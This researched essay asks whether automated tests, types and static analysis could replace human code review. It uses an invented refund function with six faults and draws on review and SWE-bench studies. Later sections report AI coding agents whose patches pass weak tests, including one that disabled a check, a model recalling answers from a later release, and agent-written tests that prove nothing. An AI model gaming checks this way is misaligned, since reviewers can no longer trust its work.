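# Can Automated Tests, Types and Static Analysis Replace Line-by-Line Human Code Review?

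## What does line-by-line review do, and which automatic checks might replace it?

In code review, someone other than the author checks a change to a program, usually before the change becomes part of it. In line-by-line review, the reviewer reads the changed lines. Many companies and open-source projects require some form of code review, which depends on people writing code slowly enough for their colleagues to keep up. Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files, run commands and tests, and submit changes with little step-by-step direction, can write code faster than that. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Quality*, thinks there is now too much code for anyone to read. Some teams therefore want automatic checks to decide which changes go in. Whether that can work depends partly on what reviewers do besides finding bugs.

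### How a change reaches the main code

Suppose someone at an online shop asks an agent to add a way for customers to claim refunds. The agent writes the code in its own copy of the codebase, runs the existing tests and fixes what fails. It then opens a pull request (PR), a proposed set of code changes for others to check before they are added to the shared code. Reviewers see the PR as a diff, which shows the lines added and removed.

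A server then runs the automatic checks. Some are gates, which a change must pass before it can be merged, and the rest are advisory. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports that at Google, a failed test or style check blocked a change unless the developer explicitly overrode it. Findings from another 110 analysis tools appeared alongside the human reviewers' comments and did not necessarily block the change.

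Next a reviewer reads the diff and comments on particular lines. The author revises the change and the checks run again, and this repeats until the reviewer approves. Then a maintainer, who decides what goes into the project, merges the PR, accepting it into the main code. The reviewer and maintainer are often the same person, but finding problems in a change is separate from having the authority to accept it.

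### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Formal line-by-line review dates from 1976, when Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* described the inspections in use at IBM. An inspection had five steps. The team got an overview of the work, each member studied the material alone, the team met to look for errors, the author fixed them, and a moderator made sure that every fix was complete. Fagan recommended a team of about four people, made up of the moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester. At the meeting, one of them paraphrased the program aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. A team got through roughly 150 lines of code an hour, and sessions lasted two hours at most because people found fewer errors after that.

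Fagan insisted that the team use the meeting only to find errors, not to redesign anything or weigh alternatives. He also preferred a moderator from an unrelated project, for objectivity. That preference is an early example of independence. A check is independent when the checker does not share the author's identity, information or sources of error.

Inspections found errors, but they were slow and everyone had to be in the same room. According to Sadowski and colleagues, most large open-source projects reviewed changes by email until the late 2000s. Companies and projects then built tools that show the diff and keep the discussion next to the lines it concerns, and GitHub made the pull request the common form. Reviews also became smaller. The median change at Google modified 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the median review took less than four hours. Most changes there drew no comment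 apart from the approval. The median change at the telecoms company Lucent had 263 lines, according to an older comparison that Sadowski and colleagues cite.

### What reviewers are trying to do

In 2013 Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, asked what Microsoft's programmers wanted from review and then looked at what they got. They watched and interviewed 17 people at work on reviews, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the top goal: 44% of the programmers ranked it first. Improving the code in ways that do not affect correctness, such as clearer names or the removal of dead code, came close behind with 39%. (The first places add up to more than the number of respondents, so some people presumably gave more than one.)

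Only 14% of the review comments concerned defects, while 29% concerned code improvements. Most of the defect comments pointed out small logic errors, such as a missed corner case; six dealt with high-level problems and five with security. Bacchelli and Bird attribute this to the difficulty of understanding changes. Reviewers said the hardest part of the job was working out why the author had made the change, and programmers rated finding defects as the goal that needs the most understanding. Most programmers (82%) said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, mainly deeper and more detailed. The written comments don't capture everything, because reviewers often went to talk to the author in person, by their own estimate 20% to 40% of the time.

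One of Google's first employees, who introduced code review there, told Sadowski and colleagues that its main aim was to force developers to write code that other developers could understand. Catching bugs was welcome but secondary. When the researchers asked 44 engineers about a change that had just been reviewed, only two said the comments had found a bug, yet all 44 called code review at Google valuable. The survey was small, and participation was voluntary.

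What people expect from review also depends on who reviews. In *Modern code review*, a set of notes on the Google paper, Reid writes that they expect education and shared norms when a project lead or new team member is involved, accident prevention between teammates, and gatekeeping when one team changes another team's code. Google makes the gatekeeping explicit by requiring three approvals for each change, usually all from one person, according to the code review chapter of its handbook, *Software Engineering at Google*. A colleague confirms that the code is understandable and does what the author claims. An owner of that part of the code agrees that the change belongs there, and may ask whether the team has the expertise to maintain it. Someone with a qualification in the programming language confirms that the style is right.

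The goals at the two companies sort into five functions.

| Function | What the reviewer asks | Goals at Microsoft (share of programmers ranking it first) | Goals at Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Does the code do something wrong? | finding defects (44%) | accident prevention |
| Keeping code maintainable | Can others read and change it later? | code improvement (39%) | readable code, shared norms |
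| Judging intent and fit | Is this the right change, in the right place? | alternative solutions (17%) | owner's view of whether the change belongs |
| Spreading knowledge | Who else now understands this code? | team awareness (9%), knowledge transfer (8%), shared ownership (6%) | education |
| Authorising the change | Who lets it in and answers for it? | transparency | gatekeeping |

The sorting takes some judgement. "Alternative solutions" goes under intent and fit because a reviewer who proposes another approach is considering whether this change is the right way to meet the need. Team awareness is mostly about spreading knowledge, but Microsoft's managers also used the term to mean that nobody should be able to change the code in secret, which is a matter of authorisation.

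### An agent's refund function

An invented example helps to keep the functions and the checks apart. The shop's agent has opened a PR with this code:

```python
def refund(order_id: str, amount: int) -> str:
    order = db.fetch_one("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = '" + order_id + "'")
    if amount > order.total:
        raise RefundError("more than the customer paid")
    payments.send_refund(order.payment_id, amount)
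    db.save_refund(order.id, amount)
    return "Refunded " + money_text(amount)

def money_text(cents: int) -> str:
    return f"€{cents / 100:.2f}"
```

The function looks up the order, rejects a refund larger than the order's total, calls the payment service to send the money, records the refund and returns a message for the customer, but it has six faults.

- (a) It confuses cents with euros. The shop counts money in cents, but the payment service expects euros, so a customer who should get €20 gets €2,000.
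- (b) It has an injection flaw. The code pastes the order number straight into a database command, so an attacker can type in text that the database will carry out as a command of its own.
- (c) It goes wrong on a second partial refund. The function compares each request with the full price of the order and ignores earlier refunds. A customer who paid €50 can claim €30 twice.
- (d) Nothing checks that the order belongs to the caller. Any customer can trigger a refund on a stranger's order.
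- (e) The function `money_text` is a copy of a helper that the shop already has. It works today, but whoever corrects the original later may not know that there is a second one.
- (f) It allows refunds at any time. The shop's staff stop giving refunds after 30 days, but nobody ever wrote that deadline down, in the task or anywhere else.

### The gates

Before coding agents existed, Bacchelli and Bird recommended that tools check for violations of team conventions, typos and dead code so that reviewers could look for deeper defects. Five kinds of automatic check matter most.

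A test runs part of a program on chosen inputs and checks whether the result is correct. The test's oracle is whatever decides that, such as an expected value, a reference program, or a person looking at the screen. A held-out test is one that the code's author, human or agent, cannot see or change.

A type checker examines code without running it. Every value has a type, such as whole number, text or date, and the checker rejects code that uses one type where the program needs another, for instance a customer's name in place of an amount.

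Linters check source code against rules about style and common mistakes, such as inconsistent names or unused variables. Teams can add their own rules, including rules about which parts of a system may depend on which.

Static analysis means examining code for faults without running it, so type checkers and linters are simple forms of it. But "static analyser" usually means a tool that also traces how values move through the program, for example from a web form to the database. A static analyser that looks for security weaknesses is usually called a SAST (static application security testing) tool.

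A proof shows mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs that someone picked. For the refund function, the specification might require that total refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid. A program called a proof checker then confirms each step of the proof.

### How good is a check?

Recall and precision measure how well a check works, whether a person or a machine performs it. Recall is the share of real defects that the check finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that point to real defects. Suppose a tool raises four alarms on the refund function, and three of them match faults on the list of six while the fourth is a mistake. Its recall is 3/6, or 50%, and its precision is 3/4, or 75%. A check with low recall misses many faults, while low precision leads people to ignore the alarms,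 which is why Google's review tool has a "Not useful" button on each automatic comment. Google fixes or switches off the analysers that collect many clicks, and Sadowski and colleagues found this feedback critical for keeping developers' trust.

Fagan measured recall in 1976, calling it "error detection efficiency". In a business program of 4,439 statements at the insurer Aetna, design and code inspections together found 82% of the known errors, meaning those found in the inspections, in later testing or in six months of use. The true recall may have been lower but not higher, because errors that nobody had noticed by then were not counted. Every measurement of recall on real software has this weakness to some degree.

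Verification checks that software meets its specification, and validation checks that it is what its users need. The missing deadline, fault (f), passes verification because the written task does not mention a deadline, but it fails validation because the shop would not want the function to handle old orders this way. Makers of safety-critical software also require tool qualification, which is documented evidence that engineers can trust a tool with a check they would otherwise do, or repeat, by other means.

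### Two positions

People who want to drop routine line-by-line review argue that agents produce more changes than a team can read, and that a reviewer with a long queue will approve whatever looks plausible. They add that even when humans wrote the code, review comments rarely addressed serious defects. Automatic checks, they argue, run on every change with the same rigour, and a team can add a new one each time a problem slips through. Osmani, who still reads some code himself, wants to save people's attention for problems that need judgement. Monperrus, in *The End of Code Review*, would keep human approval for high-risk, novel or regulated changes and leave the rest to agents. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, set a rule at the software company StrongDM that humans must not review code.

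Defenders of human review reply that automatic checks can only apply rules that someone has written down, and that much of what reviewers judge is unwritten, such as whether anybody needs the change, whether it suits this part of the system, and whether a colleague will understand it in two years. Google's handbook ranks comprehension above correctness among the benefits of review, and says that tools have reduced the need for human inspection but may never remove its value. Reading also spreads knowledge of the system among several people, and approval records who made the decision. On this view, a team that stops reading code loses these benefits even if its checks catch every bug.

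## How many defects do human reviewers catch?

To replace line-by-line review, automatic checks should do at least as well as reviewers do now. Recall, the share of defects a reviewer finds, would be the natural measure, but it can't be calculated in everyday review because nobody knows how many defects a change contained. Most researchers have counted reviewers' comments instead.

### What reviewers write about

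Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, sorted 388 defects from nine industrial reviews and 371 from 23 student reviews. They counted anything the review team agreed was a departure from quality as a defect. Under that broad definition, 75% of the defects did not affect the software's visible behavior. They called these evolvability defects, meaning problems such as duplicate code or a poor name that make a program harder to understand and change. Fault (e), the copied helper in the refund function, is an example.

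An older study by Siy and Votta, which Mäntylä and Lassenius cite, also counted false alarms. In 130 inspection sessions, 18% of the findings were faults that would make the system fail, 60% were evolvability defects and 22% were not defects, so the inspections had a precision of 78%.

Review comments don't show exactly what review fixes, because programmers ignore some of them and also correct things that nobody mentioned. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects* (Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2014) instead compared the code that programmers submitted with the code that reviewers accepted. Of more than 30 projects that claimed to review their changes, only two reviewed every change: ConQAT, a toolkit for monitoring software quality, and GROMACS, a molecular simulator. Of more than 1,400 changes made during review, about 75% again concerned maintainability and 25% function. Programmers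 discarded between 7% and 35% of the review comments, and 10% to 22% of the changes had no corresponding written comment.

*Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that about 15% of review comments at Microsoft point to a possible defect, while 50% or more are about long-term maintainability. To collect real bugs for a benchmark, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, sampled 8,639 human review threads from about a hundred popular GitHub projects, after removing comments that were very short or that the code's author had rejected. A language model then removed threads that did not describe a bug, including concerns that the code's author had cleared up in a reply. That left 865 bugs, or 10% of the threads.

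| Source | What the researchers counted | Share about faulty behaviour | Share about maintainability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siy and Votta | findings in 130 inspection sessions | 18% | 60% |
| Mäntylä and Lassenius | 759 defects from 32 reviews | about 25% | 75% |
| Bacchelli and Bird | 570 comments at Microsoft | 14% | 29% |
| Beller and colleagues | over 1,400 changes made during review | about 25% | about 75% |
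| Czerwonka and colleagues | comments at Microsoft | about 15% | at least 50% |
| Yang and colleagues | 8,639 comment threads on GitHub | 10% | not counted |

The definitions differ too much for an average to be meaningful. But in every row, only a minority of what reviewers raised was about faulty behaviour, whether they reviewed the code in a meeting or on a web page.

### Does that mean reviews do not find bugs?

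The title of the paper by Czerwonka and colleagues is stronger than its text, which supports a short talk and in which they claim only that reviews "often" fail to find functional defects that should block a change. They worried mainly about the time reviews take. Developers spent an average of six hours a week reviewing other people's changes, and the median change waited about 24 hours for all its approvals. When reviewers had never seen that part of the code before, code authors rated only 33% of their comments as useful, but by the third review of the same code the figure was about 67%. Comments were noticeably less useful once a change touched 20 or more files. They wanted companies to use review more selectively, and did not propose abolishing it.

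Monperrus cites the paper for a stronger claim, that reviewers miss deep, logic-level defects. The paper doesn't measure that. It gives the share of review comments that are about defects, which doesn't show what share of defects reviewers miss.

Two reviews of the refund function can have the same share of comments about faulty behaviour but find different numbers of faults. Suppose one reviewer leaves twelve comments, three of which point out the mix-up of cents and euros, the injection flaw and the second partial refund. Another reviewer leaves four comments, one of which points out the injection flaw. In both reviews, 25% of the comments concern faulty behaviour, but the first reviewer found three of the four faults (a) to (d) and the second found one.

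The blog Entropic Thoughts responds to the paper with older recall figures from two books. One is that code review finds a further 60% of defects for 15% more time. The other is that in the first hour of a day's reviewing, a reviewer finds about one defect every ten minutes if they read fewer than about 50 lines in that time. Mäntylä and Lassenius also quote 60%, from a paper by Boehm and Basili. Boehm also co-wrote the blog's source for this figure, so the two may be the same estimate.

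### Attempts to measure recall

People usually quote Boehm's 60% or Fagan's 82% as the share of defects that reviewers catch. Fagan's figure came from formal inspections by a whole team, so one colleague reading a 24-line diff between other tasks might catch a larger or smaller share.

Researchers have also compared inspection directly with testing. According to Beller and colleagues, most of these comparisons count only functional defects, which leaves out about three quarters of what reviewers find. Mäntylä and Lassenius make the same criticism and add that methods which run the code cannot detect evolvability defects. The comparisons can therefore show whether testers or readers find more functional defects per hour, but not that a team with good tests loses nothing by dropping review.

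Beller and colleagues cite Hatton's finding that reviewers differ starkly in how many defects they detect. In their own data, though, the number of changes did not depend on who the reviewer was. The two results are compatible if weak reviewers ask for as many changes as strong ones, but less important ones.

Researchers can plant defects in code so that they know how many there are to find. In *First Come First Served* (2022), participants reviewed a change to five files, two of which each contained a planted bug. The bugs were unrelated, and the researchers did not mention them. Half the participants, chosen at random, saw one bug in the first file and the other in the last, and the rest saw them in the reverse order. The researchers recorded which bugs each person found and how long each file stayed on the screen. Because both groups read the same code, any difference between them comes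 from the order of the files.

A controlled study like this can show what helps or hinders reviewers, but it is a poor way to set a baseline, because recall depends on which two bugs the researchers chose and on a change small enough to fit in an online session. Yang and colleagues describe another controlled comparison, in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of a review written by a language model. With that help, the developers reported more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

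### Does more review go with fewer later defects?

Some researchers measure defects in the finished software rather than the performance of individual reviewers. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, studied four releases of three open-source projects: Qt, a framework for building applications, and VTK and ITK, two toolkits for 3D graphics and image analysis. They counted the defects that developers fixed in each component, or directory of code, in the six months after release. They then used regression to estimate how the defect count varied with each of several measures while the others stayed fixed. Two of the measures were coverage, the share of changes that had a review, and participation, how much reviewers got involved. The rest described the code and its history, such as its size, earlier defects and amount of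 recent change.

In the model, components with low review coverage had up to two more defects after release than comparable components, and those with low review participation had up to five more. Coverage made a significant difference in only two of the four releases. Some releases had little unreviewed code to learn from. In Qt 5.0, 10,003 of 10,163 changes were reviewed. In VTK, 554 of 1,431 were reviewed, but only 15 components had any defects.

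A correlation like this can arise even if review prevents no defects. Monperrus objects that a careful team may both discuss its changes at length and write good tests, and the tests could account for the lower defect count. Or a component may be in such a bad state that its developers approve changes with little review, and the bad code then causes both the thin reviews and the later defects. The regression can control only for what the researchers measured, and many of those measures are correlated, so it is hard to tell which of them matter.

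Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated the analysis on the original Qt data and then on data from Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review changed from release to release and depended heavily on which of the overlapping measures they kept. Models without review measures fitted the data at least as well. Krutauz and colleagues discussed this with McIntosh, who thought review measures were unlikely to explain more than traditional ones.

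They then built Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which measures depend directly on which others. The networks had no direct link between review and later defects. Changes without discussion tended to be in files with many earlier defects, and such files went on to have more.

This weakens the evidence that review prevents defects, but it doesn't show that review is useless. Chrome's developers have to review every change, so the data mostly compare more active reviews with less active ones and give little evidence of what would happen without review. A count of later defects also leaves out bugs that reviewers caught before release.

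### When an agent wrote the code

Most of those studies predate coding agents. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored PRs. The respondents answered the same questions about PRs written by people and PRs written mainly by AI. About 65% initially trusted the AI-authored PRs less, and 11% trusted them more.

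Respondents also wanted different evidence before approving AI-authored PRs. For a human colleague's PR, the most common reason to feel sure enough to approve was that tests covered the risky behaviour (41.0%). For an AI-authored PR, only 23.8% chose tests, and 55.2% said they needed to be able to reason through the critical cases themselves. If they could not verify part of a change in time, 19.4% would block a human's PR and 43.9% an AI's. With AI-authored PRs, more respondents said they would run or inspect the tests, or rewrite part of the logic to check it. Design and maintainability ranked lower among the things they spent time on.

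Of the 158 people who explained why AI-authored PRs were harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project and 29.1% mentioned code that looked right but wasn't. Some distrusted the tests that came with the change. Many experienced reviewers regard a passing test as weaker evidence when an agent is the author, which weakens the case for merging on passing tests alone.

But these are reports of what people think they do. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision labelled as written by either a human or an AI. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was more complex. In an earlier experiment, 37 students accepted changes labelled as machine-made slightly less often, but the machine was an automated repair tool from before modern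 language models.

A laboratory study by Tang and others found evidence to the contrary. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), its 28 participants could not reliably recognise machine-written code, but those who knew where the code came from searched and checked more and repaired it better, though with a heavier mental workload. Repairing code takes longer than accepting or rejecting one revision, so there is more room for extra care to help. The study was also small, and Rahman and colleagues list its participants as students.

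Experiments that plant faults in AI-written code are rarer. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) gave 917 students AI-generated code that sometimes contained small, plausible planted bugs, such as a changed operator or number. Nearly 90% of the programming sessions ended in success, but that figure covers whole sessions, so it isn't the share of bugs a reviewer would notice by reading.

Records from real projects suggest that reviewers are commenting less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted human comments per thousand lines in open-source repositories for AI research and development. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level on PRs made with AI and to 46% on other PRs, even though the share of those other PRs that got a human review had stayed at about 80%. Reviewers may be paying less attention to everything as the volume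 grows, but larger changes, or bots that make the easy comments first, would also lower the rate.

Reviewers seem to raise familiar issues on agents' code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 19,450 comments on 3,177 agent-authored pull requests, in which reviewers frequently asked about documentation, refactoring, style, testing and security as well as correctness. It also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code.

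### Would gates find the same faults?

Evidence that reviewers find few faults does not show that gates can replace them. Suppose a reviewer finds only one of the six faults in the refund function. Recall is one in six whichever fault it is. If it is the injection flaw, a static analyser might well have caught it too, and the team would lose little without the reviewer. If it is the unwritten 30-day deadline, no gate would have checked for it.

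In *Concerns identified in code review*, Gunawardena, Tempero and Blincoe (2022) checked how many of 417 concerns raised by reviewers in seven open-source Java projects could have been found by five popular static analysers. The tools could have found 22%, and simple new rules could have found another 16% without false alarms or misses. The remaining 62% needed a person's judgement. For example, a tool can tell that a method has no documentation, but someone has to understand the code to tell that the documentation explains too little.

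So existing tools could have done some of the reviewers' work, but most of it would have remained. The 62% probably overstates what gates as a whole would miss, because the researchers did not consider tests, which might expose some of the concerns about wrong behaviour. Some of the concerns may also not have been real defects.

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark that allows a comparison between human and AI reviewers. Its open-source part has 500 bugs that human reviewers caught before merge and 500 that they missed and someone fixed later. The researchers chose this equal split, so it doesn't mean that reviewers catch half of all bugs. The best AI reviewer in the study, running on Claude Opus 5, covered 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed in its first five comments on each change. The benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody has ever noticed, so the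 AI reviewer's recall on all bugs could be lower.

A team could use the same records to find out whether its tests, type checker and analysers would catch the bugs that its reviewers caught. It would restore the code as it stood when a reviewer objected to it, then run those checks. Yang and colleagues recommend that teams build such a benchmark from their own repositories, partly because AI reviewers did much worse on one company's private code than on public projects.

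## What do tests catch, and what do they let through?

Tests probably catch a wider range of wrong behaviour than any other gate, because they run the code. But each test tries only one case. A test of the refund function might create an order for €50, refund €20 and expect the message "Refunded €20.00". If it passes, the function gave the right message for that order and amount, but it may still give the wrong one for others.

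A wrong change can pass if no test uses an input that exposes the fault. Tests that refund each order only once will miss fault (c), the second partial refund. A wrong change can also pass if the expected result, the test's oracle, is wrong. Tests usually replace the payment service with a stand-in so that no money moves, and whoever writes the test decides what the stand-in accepts. If an agent wrongly treats the real service as taking cents, its stand-in will take cents too, and fault (a) will look correct whatever amounts the tests try. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, point out more generally that running more tests samples more behaviour but does not verify the expected results.

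### What a clean run proves

If a team tests a function on n requests drawn at random from real use and all of them pass, it can put an upper limit on the function's failure rate. If the function fails on a share p of real requests, the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which this chance is below 5%. The limit is where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for large n gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 random tests without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 0.1%, but a shop with 10,000 refunds a day could still get about ten of them wrong each day.

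The rule holds only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose one request in 5,000 is a second claim that takes the total above what the customer paid. A random sample of 3,000 real requests will contain no such claim about 55% of the time. If an agent makes up 3,000 requests by refunding each order once, none will be such a claim. If customers discover that they can claim twice, such claims will become more common, and tests drawn from last year's requests will no longer resemble real use. The rule doesn't help with fault (b), the injection flaw, because attackers type database commands on purpose and honest customers almost never do.

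In most test suites, programmers pick inputs where they expect trouble instead of sampling at random. This may find more faults per test, but it doesn't give a failure rate. Estimating that rate also requires inputs that played no part in writing the code. Wu and colleagues point out that once a model has used a test result to revise its code, that test no longer counts as unseen evidence.

### Coverage and mutants

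Teams often judge a test suite by its line coverage, the share of the code's lines that run during the tests. The following test reaches 100% on the refund function:

```python
def test_refund():
    order = make_order(total=5000)
    assert refund(order.id, 2000) == "Refunded €20.00"
    with pytest.raises(RefundError):
        refund(order.id, 6000)
```

The first refund runs every line except the one that raises the error. The second, for €60 on a €50 order, runs that line. The test therefore covers every line but catches none of the six faults. To expose fault (c), a test has to refund €30 twice on the same order and expect the second request to fail, but those two calls run only lines that the test above already runs. Fault (c) is a missing check, which line coverage can't detect because it counts only lines that exist.

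For *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) built 31,000 test suites for five large Java programs and measured how many planted faults each suite detected. Bigger suites had higher coverage and detected more faults. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and detection was low to moderate. Coverage is useful for finding untested code, but a high figure is weak evidence that the tests are good.

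Planting faults in a program is a more direct way to measure what its tests catch. A mutation testing tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small deliberate change, and runs the tests on every copy. A test that fails on a mutant "kills" it, and a mutant that survives all the tests shows that they lack a check. In the refund function, one mutant might replace `>` with `>=`, so that customers can no longer get the full price back. It survives the test above, which never refunds exactly €50. Another might delete the line that saves the refund, and it survives because the test never checks the saved records.

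Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave like the original. If `money_text` multiplies by 0.01 instead of dividing by 100, it prints the same text for any amount the shop handles. No test can kill an equivalent mutant, so these mutants don't count toward the mutation score. If a tool makes 200 mutants, 10 are equivalent and the tests kill 152, the score is 152/190, or 80%. Someone has to decide which mutants are equivalent, which is often the laborious part of mutation testing.

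Mutants are useful only if tests that kill them also catch real faults. Just and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, checked this on 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For 73% of the faults, adding the test that exposed the fault also raised the mutation score. The link held after accounting for coverage. For the other 27%, the mutation score gave no sign that a test was missing. Fault (c) could easily be of this kind, because a tool can only mutate existing code, and the refund function has no code that adds up earlier refunds.

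### Checking inputs that nobody picked

In a property-based test, the programmer states a rule that must hold for every input, and a tool generates inputs to look for one that breaks it. For the shop, the rule could be that the refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid. The tool would try many sequences of refunds, soon find one that breaks the rule, and reduce it to a simple case such as two refunds of €30. This catches fault (c) without anyone choosing the amounts. But somebody has to think of the rule, and a programmer who does has nearly found the fault already.

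Fuzzing takes less thought. A fuzzer feeds a program many random or distorted inputs and usually looks only for crashes and memory errors. An order number with a stray quotation mark would break the refund function's database command, and the error message could lead a programmer to the injection flaw. A refund of the wrong amount would not crash anything, so the fuzzer would miss it. Even such crude checks can catch a lot, though. Wu and colleagues describe Opad, a tool that checks automatic repairs only for crashes and memory errors. It rejected 321 of 427 repairs that had passed their original tests but that researchers had labelled wrong.

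Differential testing runs the new program and a reference program on the same inputs and compares the results. The reference supplies an expected output for every input, including those nobody thought about. When a change should make code cleaner or faster without altering what it does, the old version can be the reference. But references have mistakes and quirks too. In one study that Wu and colleagues describe, researchers took 257 repairs that people had judged correct, compared them with the developers' own fixes, and found 16 disagreements. Ten of these revealed wrong repairs, and six were false alarms.

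### How often do wrong patches pass?

The best evidence on agents comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source Python projects, and mostly from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 human-checked tasks. Brand and Denain (2025) explain how it works in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* An agent gets the code as it stood before a fix and the users' description of the problem, then writes a patch to fix it. The benchmark then runs tests that the agent has not seen. Some failed before the human fix and should now pass, and others passed before and should still pass.

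Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, re-examined 877 passing patches from three agents. The benchmark runs only the test files that the human developer changed in the fix. When Wang and colleagues ran each project's whole test suite, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. They then had a language model write tests to find differences between each patch and the human fix, and 260 patches (29.6%) behaved differently on at least one test. The full test suites had missed most of these.

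Differing patches are not always wrong. Of the 77 that Wang and colleagues inspected, 22 were certainly wrong, 4 were correct and 51 remained uncertain, often because the task did not specify what should happen. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, if the errors they found are typical. Professional developers also have trouble judging whether patches are correct. In an older study that Wu and colleagues cite, five developers judged each of 189 patches and agreed unanimously on only 118.

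One of the wrong patches shows how this happens. In one mode, a mathematics library gave an error about imaginary coordinates when a user had entered none. The agent's patch removed the error by switching off the check in that mode, so the library now accepted imaginary coordinates as well, and the benchmark's tests didn't include any.

Other researchers added stronger tests and counted how many passing patches then failed. *UTBoost* (2025) reports errors in 92 of 584 passing patches on SWE-bench Verified. Its developers also repaired the program that reads the test results, which alone changed 79 verdicts on Verified, according to Wu and colleagues. A gate can therefore be wrong even when the tests are good.

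In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. Their new tests rejected 2,184 of them, and the leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. They read 100 of the rejected patches and found that most of the errors were faulty logic (47%) or fixes that handled the main case but missed others (35%).

| Source | Passing patches | Added check | Share that failed it |
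|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877 | each project's full test suite | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877 | comparison with the human fix | 29.6% (not all wrong) |
| *UTBoost* | 584 | generated tests | 15.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | 11,041 | tests aimed at unrun lines and at mutants | 19.8% |

These shares depend heavily on which checks are added. Yu and colleagues ran the *UTBoost* tests on their own 11,041 patches, and the tests rejected only 105, about 1%. Nobody knows how many more bad patches better tests would find, or how many of the rejected patches were acceptable.

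Yu and colleagues also compared coverage with mutants as guides for adding tests. They began with tests that a language model wrote from the task and the human fix, which rejected at least one previously passing patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for relevant lines that had not run raised the number only to 198. They then had a model write plausible but wrong versions of the human fix (mutants) and added tests to catch those the earlier tests missed, which raised the number to 251. A wrong patch often runs the same lines as a correct one, so checking a line's result matters more than running it.

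### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also fail good code, which lowers a gate's precision. While strengthening SWE-bench Verified, Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the human-written fix, and they had to rewrite or remove those tests.

The original tests had the same problem. OpenAI, which helped create SWE-bench Verified, audited 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required one particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features that were not part of the task. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a patch that solved the problem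 without a function of that name failed.

OpenAI chose tasks that its model had trouble with, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks had no flaws, about 16% of all 500 would be flawed. In 2025, Brand and Denain had estimated 5% to 10%.

An agent can pass an unfair test if it has seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that were nearly impossible from the description alone. One needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly require. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software, so the test was not really held out.

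OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, while others check so little that unfinished work passes. Engineers named weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of all the tasks. OpenAI says some tests are too strict because developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, not to judge every possible solution.

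If a team merged changes whenever the tests passed, weak tests would let faults through, while over-strict tests would hold up good changes or lead the agent to reproduce an accidental detail. Over-strict tests would also give the agent a reason to alter them.

### Tests that pass with or without the change

A new test should normally fail on the old code, because otherwise it cannot show that the change did anything. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) checked this by re-running 30 merged changes that agents had made to speed up open-source software, all of which included edits to tests. The tests could run on the old code in 28 cases, and in 17 of those they passed unchanged. Only 2 of the 30 changes came with tests that failed on the old code because it was too slow.

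One test, from a change outside this group of 30, required a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old version took about 41 microseconds, so the code could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed.

Tests pass on both versions partly because a faster function should give the same answers as before. Such tests can guard against broken behaviour, but they don't show that the function is faster. When Qi and colleagues measured the speed, 18 of the 30 changes delivered the speed-up they required, 3 were faster but fell short of the claim, and 9 showed no significant gain or were slower.

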